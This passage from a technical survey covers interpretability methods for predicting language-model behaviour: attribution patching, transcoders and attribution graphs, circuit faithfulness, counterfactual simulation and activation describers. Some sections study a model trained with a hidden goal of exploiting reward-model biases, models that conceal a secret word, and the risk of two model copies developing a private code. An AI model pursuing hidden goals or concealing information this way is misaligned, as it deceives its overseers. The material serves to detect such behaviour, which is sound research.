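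Their own method, relevance patching (RelP), keeps the formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes the output's value back through the layers using a set of rules. Several of these rules treat part of a calculation as a constant. For example, GPT-2's feed-forward blocks use a function called GELU, which multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) that rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. At x = −0.75, the factor is about 0.227 and the output is −0.17. The slope of GELU is almost zero at that point, so attribution patching predicts that changing x to 0 would barely change the output, when it would actually raise it by 0.17. RelP holds the factor at 0.227 and correctly predicts a rise of 0.75 × 0.227 = 0.17.

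The rule is still an approximation. If x changed to 1 instead, the output would rise by 1.01, but RelP would predict a rise of 0.40 and attribution patching would predict almost no change.

The table gives correlations with activation patching for four of the eight models:

| Model | Residual stream: attribution patching | Residual stream: RelP | Feed-forward blocks: attribution patching | Feed-forward blocks: RelP |
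|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.753 | 0.968 | 0.195 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.740 | 0.853 | 0.006 | 0.956 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.769 | 0.910 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.549 | 0.471 | 0.622 |

RelP did better in all these cases. For attention outputs the gains were usually small, and in GPT-2 Small attribution patching was slightly ahead, by 0.979 to 0.962. The weakest results came from Qwen2-7B, the largest model compared, where a correlation of 0.622 means that RelP's estimates account for only about 39% of the variation in the real effects. One model can't establish a trend, but anyone testing a model of this size or larger should check the top-scoring components with real patching.

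Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also note that their tasks had ready-made pairs of prompts and a single next token to measure. A tester who wants to know why a model wrote a rude paragraph may have neither.

### Splitting activations into features

Patching can show that a feed-forward block matters without showing what it contributes. Its single neurons are little help, because many of them mix unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activation h as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. In its basic form it computes

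f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁) and ĥ = W₂f + b₂

where ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, f holds the strength of each feature, and ĥ is the reconstruction of h. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions and the second penalises using many features at once. Researchers then label each feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

A sparse autoencoder describes an activation but not the calculation that produced it. A transcoder learns to predict a feed-forward block's output from the block's input, so its features can replace the block. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. Their largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about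 235 were active at a typical token.

Replacing every feed-forward block with the transcoder gives a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher. But small errors at each layer build up, so the replacement alone is too inaccurate to explain a particular output.

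### A graph for one prompt

Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt. They add an error term to each layer, which is the block's real output minus the transcoder's version. They also copy the attention weights and normalisation divisors from the original run. These corrections guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the original model, so the match isn't evidence that the two work in the same way.

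With these quantities fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, prompt tokens and error terms. An attribution graph draws each contribution as an edge. For an edge from feature s to feature t,

edge(s → t) = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

The error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the replacement explains them. They show how much of the computation the graph leaves unexplained.

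Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. The algorithm takes the size of every edge, ignoring its sign, and converts the edges into each node to shares that add up to 1. It then multiplies the shares along each path to the output. If one feature supplies 40% of another's input, and that one supplies 50% of the output's, the path counts for 0.2. When a matrix A holds all the shares, the sum over paths of every length is

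A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The default setting keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This usually cuts the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500. For a prompt that asked for an acronym, 55 nodes remained.

The graph describes one prompt because its attention weights, divisors, error terms and active features all come from a single run. Changing a word in the prompt could change any of them. The model can also use different features for two prompts with the same answer. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve.

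### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first, or it could have learned a direct association between the two cities.

The attribution graph contained two routes from Dallas to "Austin". In one, features for Dallas fed into features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to make "Austin" more likely. The other was a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin". To make the graph readable, the researchers grouped related features by hand and labelled each group before running any tests.

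According to the graph, suppressing the Dallas features should weaken the Texas features but not those for naming a capital, and this is what happened. The model then gave other state capitals. When the researchers instead suppressed the features for naming a capital, the Texas features hardly changed and the model's completions were no longer capitals.

They made a more specific prediction by swapping the intermediate step. They identified the features for California from a matching prompt about Oakland, then suppressed the Texas features in the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones. If the model looks up the capital of whatever state these features represent, it should now answer "Sacramento", and it did. The prompt still mentioned Dallas, so a direct link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced this answer.

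The tests provide less evidence about the size of an effect. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their original values, because setting them to zero did not change the output enough. They usually tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some agreement between prediction and result was also certain in advance, because with the attention weights fixed, changing a feature almost has to change the features it connects to directly. The useful evidence therefore comes from effects further along, especially on the output.

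An addition problem shows how easily a prediction can go wrong. On the prompt "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku uses one pathway for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for 9 should make the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91.

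### How often the graphs help

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their attribution graphs gave "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This estimate is an informal judgement of usefulness and doesn't measure accuracy. They chose their published cases from the successes. A tester can expect the method to reveal little on most prompts.

Attribution graphs take the attention weights as given. In one example, a model was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, and it answered "B". The graph traced this answer to a feature that was active just after option B in the prompt, but did not explain how the model had picked out 1945. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) extended the graphs to explain attention weights through interactions between features.

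Attribution can also fail on unfamiliar text. A model refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters, but the researchers could not trace the refusal back to the scrambled words because almost all the nodes on those words were error terms. Deliberately disguised requests are among the inputs safety testers most want to understand.

Ameisen and colleagues also ran a broader check on 20 prompts with the 18-layer model. They removed each feature in turn and compared the changes in later features with the influence calculated from the graph. The Spearman correlation was 0.72, so the graphs ranked the effects fairly well. In a separate test, they made the same changes to the replacement model and the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction), but they became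 less similar over further layers. Predictions are therefore more reliable for features in nearby layers than in distant ones. Testers can run such checks on other models with the open-source package *circuit-tracer* if someone has already trained transcoders for them.

### Scoring a circuit

An attribution graph describes one prompt, whereas researchers usually propose a circuit to explain a whole task. To test it, they ablate everything outside the circuit, which means replacing those activations with values that carry no information about the task. If the circuit does the work, the model should still perform well. A common measure is faithfulness:

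faithfulness = (L(circuit) − L(nothing)) / (L(full model) − L(nothing))

Here L(circuit) is the result with only the circuit intact, and L(nothing) is the result with every component ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3.5 and the fully ablated model 0, faithfulness is 87.5%. A related measure, completeness, applies the same formula to everything except the circuit. It should ideally be zero, because a high value means the circuit is missing components that can do the task on their own.

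The way ablation is done can greatly change the score. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined a well-known circuit for the IOI task in GPT-2. Its discoverers reported that it recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference when they replaced the outputs of components outside the circuit with averages over other prompts. Ablating the connections between components instead gave much higher scores, with a median well above 100% in one version. Using activations from a single other prompt gave lower scores than using averages. Ablating every token position, instead of only those outside the circuit's definition, also lowered the scores.

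The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the percentage calculation. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 2 and 2. Averaging first gives 2/2.5, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. Miller and colleagues also found that scores varied widely between prompts, with the middle half spanning up to 50 percentage points. A circuit can therefore match the model on average and still predict its output poorly on many individual prompts.

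Part of the disagreement arises because the task a circuit must perform depends on the type of ablation. Miller and colleagues demonstrated this with a tiny transformer built from a known program, which reports the fraction of characters so far that are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only the position of each character, which is the same for every input. Replacing that connection's activation with one from another input therefore changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information the program needs. The connection therefore belongs in the circuit only when ablation means setting activations to zero. Three automatic search methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly once "correct" was defined using the same ablation as the search.

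A tester should therefore choose the ablation that most resembles the change whose effect they want to predict. If the change is a different name in the prompt, it makes sense to replace the component's activations with those from a prompt with another name. A high score under that ablation would be weak evidence about the effect of deleting the component altogether.

Shared benchmarks at least hold these choices constant. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. Attribution methods and methods that use optimisation to choose which components to keep were the best at locating circuits. Entrants in a later competition on the same benchmark submitted circuits of several sizes, which the organisers scored by the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several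 methods and discarding components with unstable contributions both worked particularly well.

### Do sparse features predict better?

Features can give much smaller circuits than neurons. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues looked for circuits that match a verb to its subject in Pythia-70M, a very small model. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance on held-out examples, while roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. But the feature circuits also included the autoencoders' reconstruction errors, and performance collapsed without those from the residual stream, so the labelled features were missing some of what the model needed.

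The evidence for features as predictors is weaker. A second part of *MIB* tests whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, so that changing the variable there changes the model's behaviour as expected. Mueller and colleagues found that sparse autoencoder features did no better at this than the model's own neurons. The best method, distributed alignment search, is supervised, meaning it learns the variable's location from examples with known answers.

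A tester could also train a probe on sparse autoencoder features instead of raw activations. The autoencoder calculates its features from the activation, so they cannot contain anything about the outcome that the activation lacks, and an imperfect reconstruction may lose some of it. Features could still help when labelled examples are scarce, if a single feature closely matches the label. However, Ameisen and colleagues list poor performance on classification and steering tasks among the problems other researchers have found with sparse autoencoders. Barez and colleagues discuss failure modes including features that never activate, duplicate features, and features that differ when training uses another random seed. A tester with enough labels therefore has good reason to start with a linear probe on raw activations and use features only if they improve on it.

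Features may be more useful when the tester has no label and does not know what to look for. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had given a hidden goal. The goal was to write responses that fit the known biases of reward models, the systems that score a language model's responses during training. A feature for those biases was active on all 100 short prompts when they were formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one without that format.

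The feature was a good clue to the hidden goal, but it was active in every conversation, so its presence did not indicate which ones would bring out a bias. Suppressing it and related features did change what the model wrote. One bias was toward adding a rhyme about the poem after any poem the user requested, and suppression cut the probability of this from about 48% to 12%.

The size of an edge predicted the effect of a change less reliably. The model showed another of the biases when it answered "Chocolate" to a user who asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup. In the graph, the bias features contributed only weakly to that answer, and several other pathways contributed more, but suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables". A small contribution can decide between two close answers, so a tester also has to consider how far ahead the leading answer is.

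### Changed activations and new prompts

In all these tests, the tester keeps the prompt fixed, changes one part of the computation and predicts how the output will change. Predicting the response to a new prompt is a different problem, because nearly every activation can change at once. The Dallas graph helped the researchers predict the effect of activating California features, but they could not identify those features from it. They found them by running the Oakland prompt, which would also have shown them the model's answer to that prompt.

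Ameisen and colleagues also studied connections that stay the same for every prompt. The weight between two features has a fixed part that depends only on the transcoder, so a map of these weights could in principle describe how the replacement model handles any input. But many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so they never affect an output. Filtering the weights by how often features occur together removed many of these irrelevant weights, but it can hide cases where one feature keeps another switched off.

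The approach worked best on two-digit addition, where there are only 10,000 possible problems and the researchers could record what each feature does on all of them. Most connections between the relevant features then made sense. For example, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 fed into features for sums ending in 5, whatever the other digits were. This supports a prediction about additions outside the original graph, though only for the replacement model. Nobody can list every possible request in ordinary language, so a tester has to check on new prompts whether the same features become active and have the same effects.

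## Predicting behaviour on inputs unlike those tested

The failures that testers miss tend to come from inputs they didn't think to try, such as a question in an unexpected language or a price in an unfamiliar currency. Good results on ordinary inputs don't show how a model will behave on these, because two models can give the same outputs on every ordinary input and still follow different rules.

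Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) deliberately created this situation in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of brackets as true or false. The labels fit both a nesting rule, where a string is true if its brackets pair up properly, as in (()), and a counting rule, where it is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in any order. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either one without making a mistake in training.

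All 270 models labelled at least 99% of new strings of this kind correctly. Li and colleagues then tried strings such as )(, which the counting rule labels true and the nesting rule labels false. On 1,000 of these, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, while 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time. Another 18 answered "true" whenever the string began with an opening bracket. None of the models used this shortcut on ordinary strings, where it would have caused many errors, so ordinary test scores did not reveal it.

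*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) proposes a competition in which entrants receive a model, an olympiad mathematics problem that it solves correctly, and a type of change to the problem, and must predict whether the model will still solve the altered versions. For example, the organisers can use a template for a triangle problem to generate new side lengths and calculate the new answer. In a trial with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, a probe on the last prompt token was right in up to 58.4% of cases, and a classifier based on the model's uncertainty during its reasoning in up to 69.2%. Guessing would give 50%. The probe's reported margin of error was 7.5 percentage points, so it may have been barely better than guessing.

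### Describing the model's usual method

A model's answer to an unusual input may be more trustworthy if the model still uses the method it normally uses for that task. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) based a test on this idea in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open chat model.

They start with a high-level causal model, which describes the steps from input to answer and has a variable for each intermediate result. In one of their tasks, the language model must say whether an item's price lies between two bounds. The causal model has one variable for "above the lower bound" and another for "below the upper bound", and the answer is yes if both are true.

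Another task is name tracking, from the work on circuits. Given "Anna and Ben were working at the office. Ben decided to give a book to", the language model should answer "Anna", the name that appears only once. The causal model has a position variable that records whether that name came first or second in the opening pair. Its final step copies the name from that position.

Huang and colleagues took these descriptions from earlier research. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this approach "what-then-where", because researchers propose an algorithm and then search the network for its variables.

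### Finding a variable in the activations

The position variable may be spread over many entries of an activation, and those entries may also hold other information, which ordinary activation patching would replace too. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a small set of directions that hold the variable and swaps only the part of the activation along them. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a new set of coordinates, with some coordinates for each variable and the rest for everything irrelevant.

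Let r₁ be the activation from a base prompt and r₂ the activation from a source prompt. If the rows of a matrix Q are the learned directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the new activation is

r = (I − QᵀQ)r₁ + QᵀQr₂

The first term keeps everything in the base activation except the part along the learned directions, and the second adds the source's part along those directions. Suppose the activations have two entries, Q is the single direction (0.6, 0.8), the base r₁ is (5, 0) and the source r₂ is (0, 10). The base's value along Q is 3 and the source's is 8. Adding the difference of 5 along Q to the base gives (8, 4), which has the source's value of 8 along Q and is otherwise the same as the base.

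To learn Q, the tester needs pairs of prompts for which the causal model predicts the effect of a swap. For example, the base could be the Anna and Ben prompt, where the correct name comes first. In the source prompt, Carla and David are working together and Carla gives away the book, so the correct name, David, comes second. Moving only the position variable from the source run into the base run should make the model output "Ben", the second name in the base prompt. Neither prompt normally produces that answer, so a successful swap is good evidence that the directions encode the correct name's position and not the name itself.

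DAS adjusts Q by gradient descent to make such answers more likely, while the model's weights stay fixed. Huang and colleagues used 10,000 pairs, drawn from prompts the model had answered correctly. They measured success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted answer. The tester must also search for the best layer, token position and number of directions. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), the source of the price task, reduces this search by learning the number of directions along with Q.

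High accuracy doesn't guarantee that the variable is as abstract as its name suggests. The original DAS study found a perfect match for a variable that recorded whether one word entails another, but also found that it could be split into parts that simply identified the words. Such a variable might not work for new words.

### Transplanting the test input's variable

Once the tester has located the variable, they can use it to judge the model's answer to an unusual input. Huang and colleagues call this counterfactual simulation. Suppose the names in a test prompt are those of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese, and the model answers with the second name. The tester then takes these steps:

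1. Store the position variable from the test run.
2. Choose k verified inputs, which are ordinary prompts that the model answered correctly.
3. Run each verified input with its own position variable replaced by the stored one.
4. Count how often the model now answers with the second name in the verified prompt.

Suppose k = 10 and the model gives the second name in nine of the ten runs, so the test input scores 0.9. The model seems to have formed a clear position variable that works the same way in ordinary prompts, so its answer is probably right. On another test prompt, the model also answers with the second name, but only four of the ten runs match, for a score of 0.4. A random choice between two names would score about the same, so the model probably reached this answer some other way, and the tester has less reason to trust it.

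The score only ranks inputs, so a tester who wants a probability has to calibrate it. The score is also noisy when k is small. With k = 10, an input with a true match rate of 0.7 would produce four or fewer matches about 5% of the time.

The expected position can come from the model's answer or from the test prompt. If it comes from the answer, the method misses some errors, because a model that clearly but wrongly records "second" will give the wrong name and still match in every run. If it comes from the prompt, the tester must already know the correct position and could simply mark the answer. The method is therefore most useful for tasks where the tester can't work out the correct answer, but on those tasks it relies on wrong answers coming from unclear or unused variables.

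Huang and colleagues also tried value probing, a method that needs less compute. They trained a classifier to read the variable's value on verified inputs, then used its confidence on the test input as the score. This works if failures produce activations that fall between the usual values.

### Ten changes to five tasks

Huang and colleagues changed each of five tasks in two ways that left the correct method the same. They chose changes that lowered the model's accuracy, by 1 to 27 percentage points. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the score was the AUROC for telling them apart.

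Counterfactual simulation was the best method on 8 of the 10 changes, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of earlier methods. The table gives results for six of the changes. Output confidence is the probability the model assigns to its own output tokens, and the table shows the best of four versions.

| Task | Change | Output confidence | Last-token probe | Counterfactual simulation |
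|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name tracking | Names in Chinese | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Price between two bounds | Different currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Country of a city | Prompt in another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.939 |
| Country of a city | Example cities all in Suriname | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| MMLU exam questions | Extra, misleading option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Refusing to discuss Harry Potter | Reworded prompt | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

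The price task shows why a tester can't use ordinary test scores to choose a method for unfamiliar inputs. On ordinary price questions, the last-token probe scored higher than counterfactual simulation, at 0.955 against 0.907. With a different currency sign, the probe fell to 0.627, while counterfactual simulation fell only to 0.856.

Output confidence was also less reliable on unusual inputs, and the best way to calculate it varied. For the Harry Potter task, confidence in the answer tokens scored 0.931 with longer passages and 0.491 with a reworded prompt. Confidence in the first few tokens scored 0.626 with longer passages and 0.739 with a reworded prompt. A tester would have to know which change to expect to choose the better method.

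Huang and colleagues tested a range of shifts in the city task by changing the country that all the example cities came from. The model was 89% accurate with cities in Vietnam and 72% accurate with cities in Suriname. The AUROC of confidence in the first tokens was 0.903 for Vietnam but 0.693 for Suriname, while the AUROC of counterfactual simulation was 0.93 for both.

Some of the improvement comes from choosing which activations to probe. When the names were in Chinese, an ordinary correctness probe scored 0.607 on the last token and 0.806 on the activations that hold the position variable. Transplanting the variable raised the score further, to 0.997. But probing the position variable didn't always help. When Huang and colleagues reworded the name-tracking task, that probe scored 0.665, lower than the 0.749 from a probe on background activations, which should be irrelevant to the answer.

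### What the method costs

Counterfactual simulation generates an answer for every verified input. For the price task, Huang and colleagues read 98 output tokens, so ten verified inputs would take about 980 passes through the model for each test input, compared with 98 for output confidence. They skipped the method on a 70-billion-parameter model because of the computation it required. But the method needs no examples of wrong answers, which can be hard to collect for a model that rarely fails.

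Counterfactual simulation also needs a causal model of the task, and its results were weaker where researchers had only a partial one. On ordinary MMLU questions, it scored 0.785, while output confidence scored 0.810. MMLU mixes subjects such as law and algebra, so the causal model covered only the multiple-choice format. It described how the language model turns a chosen option into a letter, but not how the language model chooses that option.

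Even in the well-studied price task, the model sometimes seemed to skip checking the upper bound once the lower-bound check had failed, a shortcut that the causal model doesn't include. DAS assumes that a variable lies along straight directions, so it may miss one with a more complicated shape.

Most importantly for a tester, the method scores an answer after the model has produced it, so it can't list the inputs on which the model will fail. All ten changes also kept the task the same. A correct answer to an unusual input could get a low score if the model reached it in a different way.

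### Reading the rule from attention patterns

Li and colleagues wanted to use a bracket-classifying model's activations on ordinary strings to predict which rule it would follow on unusual ones. They examined the attention weights at the final position, where the model outputs its label.

A string breaks the nesting rule as soon as it has had more closing than opening brackets. If this happens at the third bracket, a head that puts a weight of 0.6 on that bracket and 0.1 on each of the others is tracking the violation. So is a head that puts much less weight on that bracket than on the others. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if its weights separate the violating positions from the others in this way on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position.

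Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on ordinary strings followed the nesting rule on most of the unusual strings. About a third of the models that followed the rule lacked the head, so its absence was weaker evidence of how a model would behave than its presence.

Examining a model's internals helped the forecast mainly when the training settings were unfamiliar. Li and colleagues developed the forecast on 150 randomly chosen models and tested it on the other 120. The presence of a hierarchical attention head had an AUROC of 0.85, but a classifier that used only each model's number of layers, number of heads and weight decay (a training setting that keeps weights small) reached 0.95. On models whose combination of depth and weight decay was absent from the fitting data, the classifier fell to 0.54, while the attention head still scored 0.73.

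They then studied 79 language models trained to turn statements into questions. The training sentences fitted both the grammatical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and another rule, which moves the first auxiliary. The two rules give different questions for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". The grammatical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", while the other gives a question beginning with "Doesn't". Having an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary predicted that a model would follow the grammatical rule on such sentences, with an AUROC of 0.76 on held-out models. Of the 59 models with such a head, 76% followed the rule, compared with about 67% of all 79 models, judging by the reported figures, so finding the head improved the forecast only modestly.

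### Heads that predict a rule without supporting it

To check whether the bracket models needed these heads, Li and colleagues ablated every head by forcing it to spread its attention evenly. Some hierarchical heads always attend more to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation. Sign-matching heads attend to violations only when the string ends in one, and to the remaining positions otherwise. Models with sign-matching heads followed the rule more after the ablation, even though having such a head had predicted that a model would follow the rule. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

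This reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the unusual strings. When they instead use behaviour on ordinary strings, which is all a forecaster would have, ablating either type of head tends to weaken the nesting rule. A quarter of the sign-matching heads change behaviour on unusual strings and consistently attend to violations, which may explain some of the difference. In the question models, ablating the predictive heads had almost no effect. Li and colleagues describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

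The ablation's effect on ordinary strings was also a poor guide to its effect on unusual ones, with a correlation of only 0.24. A low correlation is partly to be expected, because accuracy on ordinary strings fell by just 0.6% on average, which left little variation to correlate with. But a tester who ablated a head, saw no change on ordinary inputs and concluded that the head didn't matter could still be badly wrong about unusual inputs.

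### Must a predictive feature be causal?

Huang and colleagues argue that only features a model uses to reach its answers can reliably predict its behaviour. In their experiments, many activations predicted correct answers on ordinary inputs, but the few that still did so after the inputs changed were the ones that affected the answer. This is to be expected, because when an answer depends on a variable, a change in the input can disrupt the answer by disturbing the variable or by making the model bypass it, and a transplant can detect both. A feature that merely accompanies correct answers may stop doing so on a new kind of input, since the answers don't depend on it.

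Li and colleagues reply that a forecast should be judged by whether it comes true. Geneticists can link red hair to a person's response to painkillers without supposing that hair affects pain. Similarly, training that leads a model to the nesting rule may also produce a certain attention pattern, which is then a useful sign of the rule whether or not the model needs the pattern. They add that causal experiments also have a problem with unusual inputs, because a component's effect can differ between familiar and new data.

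Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different things. Huang and colleagues compare inputs within one model to predict which answers are right, while Li and colleagues compare models to predict which rule each one has learned. Suppose 80 of 100 models with a certain head follow the nesting rule, and 30 of 100 without it do. Finding the head in a new model raises the predicted chance that it follows the rule from 55% to 80%, even if removing the head wouldn't change the model's behaviour. But a model has the same heads for every input, so the head's presence can't show which of that model's answers are wrong.

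A sign that separates right from wrong answers within one model may stop working on new inputs, as the last-token probe did. Signs that distinguish between models may also become less reliable when the models are trained differently, and the bracket forecast weakened from 0.85 to 0.73 on such models. To find a sign of this second kind, a tester also needs many similar models with known behaviour. A developer who trains many versions of a small model might have them, but someone testing a single large model usually won't. Li and colleagues acknowledge that individual heads matter less in larger models, which would make the signs harder to find.

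Causal evidence is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a forecast. Huang and colleagues found variables in early layers that strongly affected the answer but predicted correctness poorly, probably because the model is just as likely to compute them when it goes on to make a mistake. A tester with one model has good reason to try features with a causal role first, but can only find out whether the forecast holds by testing it on changed inputs.

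### An input designed to fail

Knowing how a model works can also suggest an input that will make it fail. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to keep count of the characters in each line. In one prompt with 50-character lines, the current line has 42 characters and the next word is "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line.

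The model holds the character count in a six-dimensional part of the activation. Replacing that count with a different one changed whether the model broke the line, which showed that the model uses it. Attention heads compute the count by attending to the previous line break and estimating how much text has followed it.

Gurnee and colleagues then examined the same heads on a wider range of text. In records of changes to program code, where the characters @@ mark off parts of a line, the heads sometimes attended to @@ instead of the previous line break. This suggested that @@ would disrupt the count in ordinary prose, where it has no such role. When they inserted @@ into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length, the heads attended to both @@ and the previous line break, and the model became less likely to predict a new line. They call this a "visual illusion", by analogy with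 drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

To see whether any odd characters would do the same, they inserted 180 two-character strings at the same positions. Most had a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few badly disrupted the line-break prediction, and most of these were also symbols used in code, such as >> and ||. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the probability of a line break more, as the explanation predicts.

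Unlike counterfactual simulation, this method led the researchers to a failing input before they had run the model on it. The evidence comes from one model and a narrow task. The clue also came from code, where the heads already behaved differently, and a tester who had studied the heads only on prose would have had no particular reason to try @@.

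## Having a second model describe the activations

Most of the methods so far require the tester to choose something in advance, such as a label, a pair of prompts or a causal model. A describer, such as the activation oracle in the car-wash experiment, is a language model that writes about another model's activations in ordinary sentences, whereas the lenses read out single tokens. The tester can ask a describer "Does the model think it is being tested?" without collecting labelled examples, and some describers don't need a question.

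### Learning from questions with known answers

A describer is usually a copy of the tested model with extra training. The main difficulty is that nobody knows the correct description of an activation. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) avoided this problem by giving the tested model an instruction and asking the describer about its effects. For example, the prompt might be "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?", with the question "How will the assistant speak?" and the answer "Like a pirate". They used an OpenAI model to write 16,732 such examples.

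The activations come from layer 15 of the tested model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and enter the describer at its first layer, followed by the question. If a₁, a₂, … are the tokens of the correct answer, training minimises

−Σ log p(aₜ | activations, question, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

The describer is trained with ordinary next-token prediction, with activations as an extra input. If it always received the activations at the word "pirate", it could learn to copy the word. Pan and colleagues therefore sometimes supplied only the activations from the question about the sky, where attention has already moved some information about the instruction.

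One test of the describer used a hidden system prompt to make Llama pretend to be a famous scientist. The describer received activations from the user's message alone, while GPT-4 read both the message and Llama's reply. The describer identified the scientist 18.7 percentage points more often than GPT-4. However, the activations depended on the system prompt, which GPT-4 never saw. A tester who can read that prompt would learn nothing new from the describer.

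Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained describers on a wider range of tasks. They combined the LatentQA examples with yes/no questions about texts and a task that needs no labels, in which the describer predicts up to 20 tokens before or after the ones whose activations it receives. The objective is still to predict the right answer's tokens. They add each activation v to the describer's own activation h at a placeholder token:

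h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The rescaling gives every activation the same relative strength, whatever layer it comes from. Training used about a million examples and took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B.

### From activation to text and back

In May 2026, researchers at Anthropic introduced a describer that learns without questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of the tested model together:

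1. They take an activation h from one layer and scale it to length 1.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives h in place of a token and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only z and outputs an estimate ĥ of the activation.
4. Training adjusts both copies to reduce the average of ‖h − ĥ‖².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with smaller reconstruction errors more likely.

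This objective doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, so the two copies could develop a private code. To discourage this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation, then penalised the verbaliser for drifting too far from that starting point. They found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse.

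They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, where h̄ is the average activation:

FVE = 1 − mean‖h − ĥ‖² / mean‖h − h̄‖²

Always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions missed 20% to 40% of the variation.

### Secret words and bad advice

A fair test of a describer needs a fact that is not in the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B trained by other researchers to play Taboo, in which the model hints at a secret word but never says it. The test prompts did not contain the word, and the oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On models that follow a hidden, encoded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%.

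The Taboo result is a large improvement, but the oracle was still wrong about four times in five. The best black-box method had the model complete a user message that began with words like "The secret is". The oracle beat this method on only two of the three kinds of secret.

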